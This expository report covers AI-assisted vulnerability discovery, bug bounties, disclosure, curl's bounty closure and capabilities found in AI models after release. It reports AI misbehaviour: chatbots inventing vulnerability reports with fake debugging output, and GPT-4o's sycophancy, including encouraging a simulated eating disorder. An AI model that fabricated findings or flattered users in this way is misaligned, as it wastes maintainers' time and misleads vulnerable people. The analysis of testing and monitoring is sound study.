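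The two bugs count against the strong form of Raymond's claim. OpenBSD's developers had made a point of auditing their code, and FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested open-source programs, so neither had been as neglected as OpenSSL. Raymond wrote "quickly", but these bugs took 27 and 16 years to find. A defender could still reply that Raymond wrote "almost every", and that two bugs are little evidence about the thousands that people did find in time.

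The same finds support Raymond's point about variety, that a new person might bring skills that make a hard bug easy. A language model brings a combination of skills that neither the human readers nor the automated tests had. Anthropic also ran three of its models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. The two earlier models each reached the third step once. The third, Mythos Preview, reached the fifth step, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. All three models made the same number of attempts, so the difference came from what each model could do.

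Estimates that a program's vulnerabilities are running out therefore apply only to the kinds of search already tried. Ozment and Schechter's 68% estimate described what the searchers of 1998 to 2005 were likely to find. People reported 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD over 22 years, and a search costing under $20,000 then produced several dozen more findings, though some may be too minor to appear in such a record. In Brady and colleagues' account, a newcomer likewise quickly finds important bugs in a program that another team has finished testing.

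Cheap searching also means that a project no longer needs a volunteer who happens to be curious about one file and skilled enough to see what is wrong with it, because a run costs about $20 and can start anywhere in the code. Somebody still has to pay for the runs, check the results and write the patch. At the time of the April announcement, Anthropic had found far more bugs than developers had fixed, although Torvalds thought that finding a bug was harder than fixing it. Anthropic was limiting its reports to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain the code.

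Attackers can use the same kind of search. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release such models carelessly. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, and how much this helps depends on how many patches they can write and install before attackers get a comparable model. In October 2026 Anthropic widened access, offering its most capable models with fewer restrictions to security professionals who qualify.

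## What do bug bounties add, and where do they fail?

Heartbleed survived for two years partly because every company that relied on OpenSSL could assume that somebody else was checking the code. A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to check, because it is a standing offer to pay them for valid reports of vulnerabilities. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), the browser company Netscape ran an early one in 1995, and many large technology companies now run their own. In 2016 the Pentagon offered rewards to hackers who broke into its systems and reported how they did it.

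### From permission to payment

Suppose a bank sets up a bug bounty. It first publishes the scope, which lists the websites and apps outsiders may test and the methods they must avoid, such as opening other customers' accounts. It also gives legal permission to test within those limits, because breaking into the bank's computers without permission could be a crime even if the intruder meant well.

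A hunter who finds a flaw sends the bank a description and the steps to reproduce it. The bank's staff then triage the report, rejecting it if it describes no security problem and otherwise rating its urgency as low, medium, high or critical. If two hunters report the same flaw, the bank normally pays only the first. This encourages hunters to report quickly, but it leaves some of them unpaid for their work. Once engineers have fixed the flaw, the bank and the hunter can publish the details.

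Many organisations run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, which advertises them and passes on reports and payments. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, collected data on 212 HackerOne programmes in the winter of 2018–19. HackerOne expected a first reply within five days and triage within ten. On average, organisations met this standard in 97% of responses, but five met it less than 20% of the time.

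### Telling the maker first

Someone who finds a vulnerability could publish it at once, which warns users but also tells attackers where to look. If the finder tells only the maker, the maker may never fix it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public on an agreed schedule. Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

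A disclosure deadline works only if the software maker believes the flaw will be published when it passes, and a strict deadline can cause conflict. Wooyun, once China's main reporting platform, published flaws after a delay to push organisations into fixing them. Walshe and Simpson list the resulting disputes as one reason it closed in 2016, when police arrested several of its members.

Security specialists give publicly known vulnerabilities a shared identifier, the CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone who uses the software knows they are talking about the same flaw. CVE-2026-92392, for example, is a flaw in curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs inside phones, cars and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl since the 1990s, explains the project's procedure in his blog posts of autumn 2026, including *curl on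 OSS-Scanner*. Each number has its own advisory, which gives the kind of mistake and the affected versions.

A hospital can then search its computers for the affected versions, and a router vendor can state that its latest update fixes the flaw with that CVE number. Neither has to work out whether two differently worded warnings describe the same flaw.

The number of CVEs is still a poor count of flaws. In the records of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, Sivagnanam and colleagues found 21,169 valid security reports, of which only 3,166 had a CVE number. Many of the others concerned versions that had not yet reached ordinary users. A maker also can't simply refuse a number to a real but trivial flaw, because the CVE system has an appeals process and somebody else would assign one, Stenberg writes.

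### Why a wide pool of hunters helps

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) directly tests the idea that each new tester finds things that others miss. It studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016, recording each reward, its date and its recipient.

Few bug bounty hunters find many bugs in any one programme. The chance of reaching a *k*-th find fell roughly as 1/*k*^1.85, so on the fitted curve a hunter was about 3.6 times less likely to reach a second find than a first, and about 70 times less likely to reach a tenth. Total earnings rose with each find, but too slowly to make up for the falling odds, and the expected payoff for the tenth find was about a third of that for the first. Across all the programmes together, the chance fell only as 1/*k*^1.05 and the expected payoff rose slightly,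 so hunters had a financial incentive to switch programmes.

The number of flaws found in a bug bounty programme grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.1, so a programme with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues see this as support for Brady and colleagues' theory, because each hunter seems to bring a particular set of skills to a product, find the flaws those skills can reveal and leave the rest for others. They advise organisations to focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who have already done well.

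The figures do not prove that extra hunters cause extra finds in that proportion, since a large product with many flaws would attract more hunters and yield more finds. The data also cover only rewarded reports, so hunters who found nothing do not appear, and nobody knows how many hours any hunter spent.

New programmes also take bug hunters from old ones. In the simplest version of the team's analysis, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at every existing one. Younger programmes lost the most, although the researchers had expected the oldest to. Bug discoveries in a programme peaked within weeks of its launch and then fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, so the rate drops to about 40% of its earlier level when ten times as much time has passed. If a company's bounty reports dwindle, its software may therefore be safer, or the hunters may have gone elsewhere.

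Most reports also come from a small share of registered users. Walshe and Simpson found that the 100 users with the highest reputation on HackerOne had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 vulnerability reports. Raising the reward did little to widen this pool, since the average payment explained only about 5% of the differences between programmes in the number of reports.

### What outsiders find, and what it costs

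Walshe and Simpson estimated that the average bug bounty programme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of $126 to $334 a day. They estimated that hiring one more software engineer in London would cost $65,133 in the first year. An average programme received 156 valid reports a year, at about $540 per report. An engineer would have to find about 120 flaws a year to match that cost per report.

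| Severity | Share of recent disclosed reports | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8.5% | $7,924 |
| High | 19.6% | $2,610 |
| Medium | 33.5% | $786 |
| Low | 28.8% | $225 |
| No rating above zero | 9.6% | $0 |

From these shares, Walshe and Simpson expect an average programme to learn of 13 critical flaws a year. That is probably too many, since 13 critical flaws at $7,924 each would cost about $103,000, more than the whole yearly bill. The severity figures come from 3,000 reports that organisations chose to disclose, and those are likely to be more serious than the rest.

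The comparison with an engineer also leaves out the time staff spend reading reports. HackerOne's public totals show what organisations paid hunters. A worthless report adds nothing to those totals but may still take hours to reject.

Whether a bug bounty is worth the money depends on what the company's own staff would have found without it. Sivagnanam and colleagues examined this for Chromium, using reports from September 2008 to February 2021. Outsiders sent 9,537 of the valid reports, Google's staff sent 4,127, and its automated tools produced 7,505. Among flaws in the versions that ordinary users had, 43% of the staff's reports concerned memory-boundary errors, compared with 22% of the outsiders' reports. A larger share of the outsiders' reports concerned the user interface, and a smaller share concerned high-severity flaws.

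The two groups therefore complement each other to some extent. But the study compares the kinds of flaws they found and does not measure how many of the outsiders' discoveries the staff would have made a month later.

Sivagnanam and colleagues point out that a report is most useful when an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the staff did. They identified 170 Chromium flaws that attackers had already used, 92 of which outsiders had reported. The exploited flaws were about as severe as the rest but more often involved mistakes in managing memory and other resources. The researchers suggest that bounties could pay more for the kinds of flaw that attackers prefer.

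### How soon somebody else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery is the chance that a second party independently finds a flaw that somebody already knows about. Secrecy carries little risk when this chance is close to zero, but when it is high, a maker who leaves a reported flaw unfixed for six months puts its users at risk, and a government that keeps a flaw secret for spying leaves its own citizens exposed.

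Two 2017 studies reached quite different estimates of how often separate parties find the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% had a second discoverer within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used a private collection of about 200 exploits (working attacks) for vulnerabilities that were mostly unknown to the public. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stock each year.

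| Study | Flaws examined | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Reports on widely searched software | 15–20% within a year |
| RAND | A secret stock of working attacks | 5.7% a year |
| Sivagnanam and colleagues | Chromium security reports | About 10%, at any time |
| Ozment, as Sivagnanam and colleagues cite him | Flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins | 7.7%, from 14 cases |

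Much of the gap comes from how the studies detected rediscovery. Duplicate reports to a browser's maker show it directly, and bounties encourage many people to search the same popular programs. RAND could count a rediscovery only when someone made it public, so it missed anyone who found the same flaw and kept it secret. The flaws RAND studied also came from skilled professionals and may have been harder to find than most.

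Rediscoveries also cluster soon after the first report. The curve fitted by Sivagnanam and colleagues gives an unpatched Chromium flaw about a 2% chance of a second report one day after the first, 0.2% on the tenth day and 0.02% on the hundredth. One likely reason is that a code change or a new tool makes a flaw visible to several people at once. Half of the patches reached users within 55 days, but by then most rediscoveries had already happened.

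The choice of estimate changes how urgent a fix looks. If a maker holds 1,000 reported flaws for 90 days, others would find about 14 of them in that time at RAND's rate, about 54 at a rate of 20% a year, and about 90 on the Chromium curve. Only some of those finders would be hostile.

The rediscovery studies also help estimate the unknown in Rescorla's argument against publishing vulnerabilities, which is the chance that an attacker will find an unpublished flaw independently. In the earlier example, where public attacks did 100 units of damage and secret ones 20, publication reduced expected damage only if that chance was above 83%. None of the studies supports so high a figure for a single year. But automatic updates have made public attacks less damaging since he wrote. If they cut the damage from 100 to 5, the threshold falls to 20%. The chance of rediscovery would pass 20% after about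 four years at RAND's rate, or one year at the top of Herr, Schneier and Morris's range, if the rates held steady and every finder were hostile.

All of these estimates predate language models that can search code. When thousands of people put similar questions to the same few models, they should find the same flaws more often than people with different training would. An AI scanner reported flaws to curl in November 2026, and Stenberg writes that if his project had not asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found and reported them.

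### The end of curl's bounty

curl started its bounty in April 2019 and closed it on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It paid $500 for a flaw of low severity and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how seven experienced volunteers and staff handled the reports. Someone usually replied within an hour. Several members then spent anything from hours to days testing the claim. By September 2025 they had received almost 600 reports and were getting three or four a week, about twice the average rate since 2019.

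*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg said that about one in six reports to curl used to describe a real vulnerability, but that the share had dropped to one in 20 or 30. He blamed people who asked a chatbot to find a security problem and sent in whatever it produced. In May 2025, one report described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a demonstration and the output of a debugging program, but the output was fake and the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl.

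Offering money for reports became a problem once chatbots made them easy to write. When a convincing report took days, a one-in-30 chance of $500, worth about $17 on average, did not justify the work. Chatbots cut that work to almost nothing, so almost any chance of a reward was worth taking, and people labelled their reports critical in the hope of $10,000.

The time needed to check each report did not fall. Suppose three members of the team spend two hours each on a report. If one report in six describes a real flaw, they work 36 hours for each flaw they find, compared with 150 hours if only one in 25 does.

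Stenberg first tried milder measures. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule helped only a little. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 January 2026, the team received seven reports in 16 hours, some of which identified real bugs but none a vulnerability. A notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* said that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

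A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for a valid one. A reporter would then need a better than even chance of being right to expect a profit, which would stop guesswork. The fee might also stop an honest student who has found a flaw but can't pay, and it would do nothing about large numbers of correct reports.

Stenberg also said in the same talk that AI tools, used by people who checked the results, had found more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. The tools could detect, for example, that a comment no longer described what the code did.

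### More good reports than the team could handle

On 4 February 2026 Stenberg wrote that early figures suggested ending the payments might not make much difference. A member of his audience said that their own project, which had never offered a bounty, had seen security reports rise by 600%. curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, but decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

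Stenberg says reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and the team now has to handle many reports that are mostly accurate. Ending the bounty may have driven off people who wanted easy money, and better AI models may have stopped inventing functions. The bounty ended and the models improved within the same few months, so we can't tell from curl's record how much each change contributed.

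In May, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) described a scan of curl by Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had found the old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. According to daily.dev's summary, *mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the scan claimed five vulnerabilities, but only one was confirmed, and it was of low severity. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg praised the scan's explanations but concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", because earlier AI tools had led to more fixes.

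Stenberg's comparison is hard to interpret because earlier tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes, and he noted that new bugs were getting harder to find. A low count from the last tool could mean that the tool is ordinary or that few bugs were left. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanning service reported CVE-2026-92392, which Stenberg called one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. A malicious server could, in rare conditions, take control of a program uploading data to it, though a crash was much more likely. If that bug was already in the code in May, the Mythos scan missed it.

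The scanning service OSS Scanner shows how much checking even accurate reports require. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The confirmed share of 11% looks low partly because curl had become stricter about what it called a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that users had not run into these problems, whereas a user who reports a bug has usually just been affected by it.

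By mid-November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. To rest, its maintainers had accepted reports only from paying customers between 1 July and 3 August, according to *Curl Will Stop Accepting Vulnerability Reports for a Month* on the Russian technology site OpenNET.

On 26 October, curl stopped handling flaws of low or medium severity privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, asks people to post them on GitHub, where anyone can read them before a fix exists. High and critical flaws stay private. Over 90% of recent reports had been rated below high severity. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to judge reports and check patches, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use the flaws.

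That trade makes sense if many searchers can find the same minor flaws with the same tools, because secrecy then protects users less. It makes less sense if people underrate a flaw when they post it, because curl can't make the flaw secret again. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

### A legal duty to report

Bounties and coordinated disclosure depend on people choosing to take part. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital parts to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using. A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix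 or other remedy becomes available.

The duty covers only flaws that attackers have used and the manufacturer knows about. Sivagnanam and colleagues could identify only 170 flaws that attackers had used among 21,169 valid Chromium reports, under 1%. Manufacturers can also miss attacks, since those using Heartbleed left no trace in most servers' ordinary logs.

While the EU was drafting the law, security specialists objected that authorities would collect details of unpatched flaws, which spies or thieves would want. The 24-hour warning need not contain much detail, and the law lets authorities delay sharing information in some cases, but these provisions only reduce the risk.

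The duty mostly doesn't cover volunteers who give their code away outside any business. But a company that sells a router containing curl must report a flaw in curl if attackers use it to break into the router, even though the company didn't write the faulty code.

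## What have users found in AI models after release?

Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulation on the grounds that users find new capabilities in AI models after release. A general-purpose language model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test, and people keep finding better ways to use it. Anderljung and colleagues write that users have shown "significant creativity" in this and have got more out of models than the developers expected. A safety assessment can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. They want developers to watch for new information about a released model's capabilities and to repeat the assessment when something significant turns up.

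They list five techniques that can raise what a model does after release.

| Technique | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Training a model on labelled propaganda so that it can detect more |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The question, which now asks for the working | Adding "Let's think step by step" |
| External tools | What the model can use while it answers | A calculator or a search engine |
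| Automated prompt engineering | The prompt, which a language model writes and improves | Showing a model some inputs and outputs and asking what the instruction was |
| Programs built around models | The software that connects the model's steps | LangChain, a toolkit for building applications |

The list shows that a finished model can improve, but it doesn't record what developers expected. Professional researchers published several of the techniques, so "users" here includes them as well as ordinary customers. To judge the claim about expectations, we need cases where we can compare what a developer reported with what somebody found later.

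### Asking for the working

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and let selected outsiders use it that summer. In its paper on the model, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but correctly answered only about 21% of short calculations such as 7 + (3 × 5). Within months, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were reporting that the model did arithmetic better when a character in the story explained each step. These reports were anecdotes, since players shared the conversations that worked and kept no count of the others.

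In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solved more problems when the prompt included a few examples with the working written out. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, from the University of Tokyo and Google, found that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" could produce much of the same improvement. They tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had later trained to follow instructions, giving it the same questions with and without the phrase. When they used the phrase, they then gave the model its own working and asked for the final answer.

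| Test | Plain question | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, 600 school word problems | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K, harder school word problems | 10.4% | 40.7% |

When they replaced the phrase with "Don't think. Just feel." the MultiArith score was 18.8%, so the gain didn't come simply from adding words.

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the text it works from. Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 15. If it must answer immediately, it has to work out 33 in one step. If it first writes that 4 × 12 is 48, it only has to subtract 15 from 48.

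The weights were the same with and without the phrase, so the model already had the ability but needed a prompt that elicited it. Kojima measured the effect about two years after GPT-3 was announced, although the version he tested was only months old. A tester who had thought of the phrase could have shown its effect with a few hundred questions.

The nearest counterpart in medicine is a doctor's discovery of an off-label use, such as propofol for itching, but the effect of the phrase "Let's think step by step" was much easier to prove. Kojima and colleagues could ask the same model the same question with and without the phrase, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the test within hours.

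The phrase now adds little, because since late 2024 OpenAI and other developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, whether or not the user asks. Users instead choose how much reasoning the model does. A tester who sets this too low can underestimate the model, as OpenAI's first tests of GPT-3 did.

### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Users needed no new idea to notice this, because it appeared in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company had made before the launch.

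| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy |
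| A trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to choose between the good figures and the testers' unease. It chose the figures, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was misleading because it judged the update partly by the same kind of rating that OpenAI had used to train it. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, and an automated system scores them and adjusts the model towards replies that score higher. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

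A bigger trial would not have helped. If 55% of users prefer the more flattering of two versions, that version would win a trial of 100 users about four times in five, and a trial of 10,000 almost every time. The sycophancy was not rare either. If one reply in 20 was noticeably sycophantic, 200 test conversations would have contained about ten examples, but nobody was counting them.

OpenAI released the update between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and monitored its use over the next two days. Users complained, and some tested the model deliberately. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation.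 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This case only partly supports Anderljung and colleagues. Release made the fault obvious, but a few testers had sensed it before release, so OpenAI could have found it then by taking them seriously. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. Neither account gives the number of complaints or of users in the trial, so we can't tell what share of users noticed the fault.

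OpenAI's sycophantic update most closely resembles a faulty software release. Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised OpenAI's first account of it as thin, compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. But engineers can reproduce a crash and usually agree that it is a fault, whereas sycophancy is a matter of degree and some users enjoyed it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no test to measure how far the update departed from them.

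The thumbs-up ratings in the misleading trial stood in for whether ChatGPT was good for its users, much as tumour shrinkage stands in for patient benefit when the FDA grants a cancer drug accelerated approval. OpenAI could replace the model for everyone within a day because the model ran on its own servers, whereas a drug company cannot remove a drug from patients who have already taken it.

OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had no announcement to check it against. The company promised to announce even subtle changes in future, add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a launch. It also planned an early test phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

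### An amateur and a 60-year-old conjecture

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left well over a thousand problems scattered through his papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which at the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is open or whether somebody solved it decades ago and most mathematicians forgot.

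By then, OpenAI had made substantial claims about mathematics. In July 2025, its experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The November paper on GPT-5 included four new mathematical results that its human authors had checked. But nobody had shown that a model on sale to the public could settle an open Erdős problem without a mathematician's guidance.

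Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, two friends in their early twenties gave batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's public model at the time. Kevin Barreto was studying mathematics at Cambridge, and Liam Price had left university before finishing. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problems as easier than they were. A tester who described the problems as unsolved would have underrated the model.

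On Christmas morning Barreto announced a proof for Problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a proof for Problem 728, a question about divisibility, and this time a literature search found no earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. Barreto had used Harmonic's program Aristotle to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The strategy was similar to earlier work by Erdős and the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noticed that the method could prove a stronger result.

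Problem 1196 was more substantial. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*, using natural logarithms. The score of {2, 5, 9, 21} is about 0.91, and the set of all primes has the highest score, about 1.64. In the 1960s, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is larger than some number *x*, the highest possible score falls towards 1 as *x* grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best earlier upper bound, about 1.399.

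On Monday 13 April 2026, Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, a successor that OpenAI had released weeks before. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he knew nothing of the problem's history and used a single prompt. The model returned a proof after about 80 minutes.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues explain the idea in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). They start with a large number *n* and divide it by a randomly chosen factor that is a prime or a power of a prime. Each power of a prime *p* that divides *n* has a log *p* / log *n* chance of being chosen. For *n* = 12, the chance is 28% for 2, 28% for 4 and 44% for 3. Repeating this produces a chain in which each number divides the one before it.

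Since no member of a primitive set divides another, a chain can include at most one member of the set, so the chances that it includes each member add up to no more than 1. Mathematicians can also run the process upwards from 1, multiplying instead of dividing, so that the chance of including a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*). For a set of large numbers, these chances add up to almost exactly the set's Erdős score, so the score can't be much above 1.

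Price could not check the proof himself. He sent it to Barreto, who alerted specialists. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what the model meant. He and Tao then shortened the argument, and the company Math Inc. produced a version that Lean could check. The paper by Alexeev and colleagues, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, credits the initial proof to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro. Boris Alexeev, one of the paper's eight authors, works at OpenAI.

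The formula behind the chain was well known in related areas of mathematics. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same standard moves, and that the problem may have been easier than people thought. Lichtman wrote in the discussion on Bloom's website that he had periodically consulted researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with mixed results on small cases of his own approach. Price did not suggest an approach, so the model was free to choose a different one.

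A doctor's off-label discovery is a fair comparison, because in both cases a user proposed something new and specialists had to establish whether it was true. Confirming an off-label use takes a controlled trial, whereas a single correct proof settles a mathematical question. People still have work to do after a computer checks a proof. Barreto could not have learned from Lean that Erdős had already solved Problem 333. Lean also doesn't establish that a formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask. For example, Problem 728 has easy solutions unless mathematicians add a condition to exclude them.

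AI use by outside mathematicians has also created the problem that curl's maintainers faced. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to check a proof were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but a specialist may need days to check an ordinary written proof.

### Successes without a count of attempts

Readers mostly hear about successful proofs and widely shared complaints. In the discussion of Problem 1196, a mathematician warned of "survivor bias" because people were running thousands of attempts on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successful ones. Nobody knows how many attempts hobbyists have made, so the success rate can't be calculated from the published proofs. Ten proofs would mean a rate of 1% if there were 1,000 attempts, but 0.01% if there were 100,000.

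The successes are hard to count. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Erdős problem 397, which AI solved, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese Olympiad team selection test. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists many open problems that mathematicians say they solved with AI, but a language model judged each problem's status from the authors' own descriptions, so the list is not a count of confirmed solutions.

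Other teams recorded how many problems they tried.

| Team | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and others, January 2026 | 700 that Bloom's website listed as open | 4 solved, and old solutions found for 9 more |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 open problems already written in formal logic | 9 solved |
| *FrontierMath Erdős*, September 2026 | 68 open problems | One model solved 2, and four others solved none |

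*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the January figures as a success rate of 13 in 700. The 13 include solutions that already existed, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. The May figures give a clearer rate of about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to avoid survivor bias. It used 68 problems chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, allowed $300 for each and had a computer verify every solution. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10%. For a model that solved none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.4% on the success rate. That limit applies only to attempts at $300 per problem, and a model that failed might have succeeded with a larger budget.

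A low average can hide large differences between problems. After Price's success, the company Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on Problem 1196 ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Eight runs claimed a proof, according to a mathematician who skimmed them and posted the result on Bloom's page, *Erdős Problem #1196*. The other two didn't find one, and one of those stopped after two minutes, possibly because of a fault. Most of the runs used a random chain, but none emphasised the one in Price's proof.

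If the model had a 3% chance of solving any problem on any attempt, eight successes in ten would be practically impossible. Problem 1196 evidently suited the model, while many others did not. A hobbyist can therefore help by trying one problem after another, even without understanding them, to find those a model can already solve. Ten runs on a problem chosen because the model had just solved it are weak evidence of how the model will do on the next problem on the list.

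For a few months, people outside the AI companies were ahead of them on these problems. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were interested in the problems. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, wrote that no earlier proof by AI had come close to it. Users may have led at first partly because they were putting more time into these problems than the companies were.

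None of these counts measures how often users exceed developers' expectations. That would require recording what a developer expected a model to be unable to do, then counting how many of those predictions users proved wrong and how many held. The predictions that held would be hard to count from published work, because people rarely write papers about failing to get a model to do something. Anderljung and colleagues recommend monitoring models after release and reassessing them. A few real discoveries are enough to justify that, but a developer would need the rate to estimate how many dangerous abilities its tests had missed.

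## Which lessons about testing before release hold for AI models?

The rule of three applies to prompts as well as to patients. If an AI model gives no harmful answer to 10,000 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and a billion uses at that rate would produce 300,000 harmful answers. To lower that limit to 300, a developer would need 10 million tests without a failure.

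The limit holds only if the test prompts resemble those that users will send. Suppose all 10,000 test prompts are in English, 5% of real use is in other languages, and the model fails on 1% of that 5%. A billion uses would then produce 500,000 failures, well above the limit, and more tests in English would reveal none of them. Developers also often choose test prompts that are likely to cause trouble. A clean result on those is reassuring, but it can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use.

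### From a small test to a large release

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the absence of failures. AI testers can also measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce 99 refusals and then dangerous instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. They estimate it by sending the prompt many times or, with less computation, by reading the probability that the model assigns to one particular sentence. Doctors would have something similar if they could measure each healthy trial patient's risk of liver failure.

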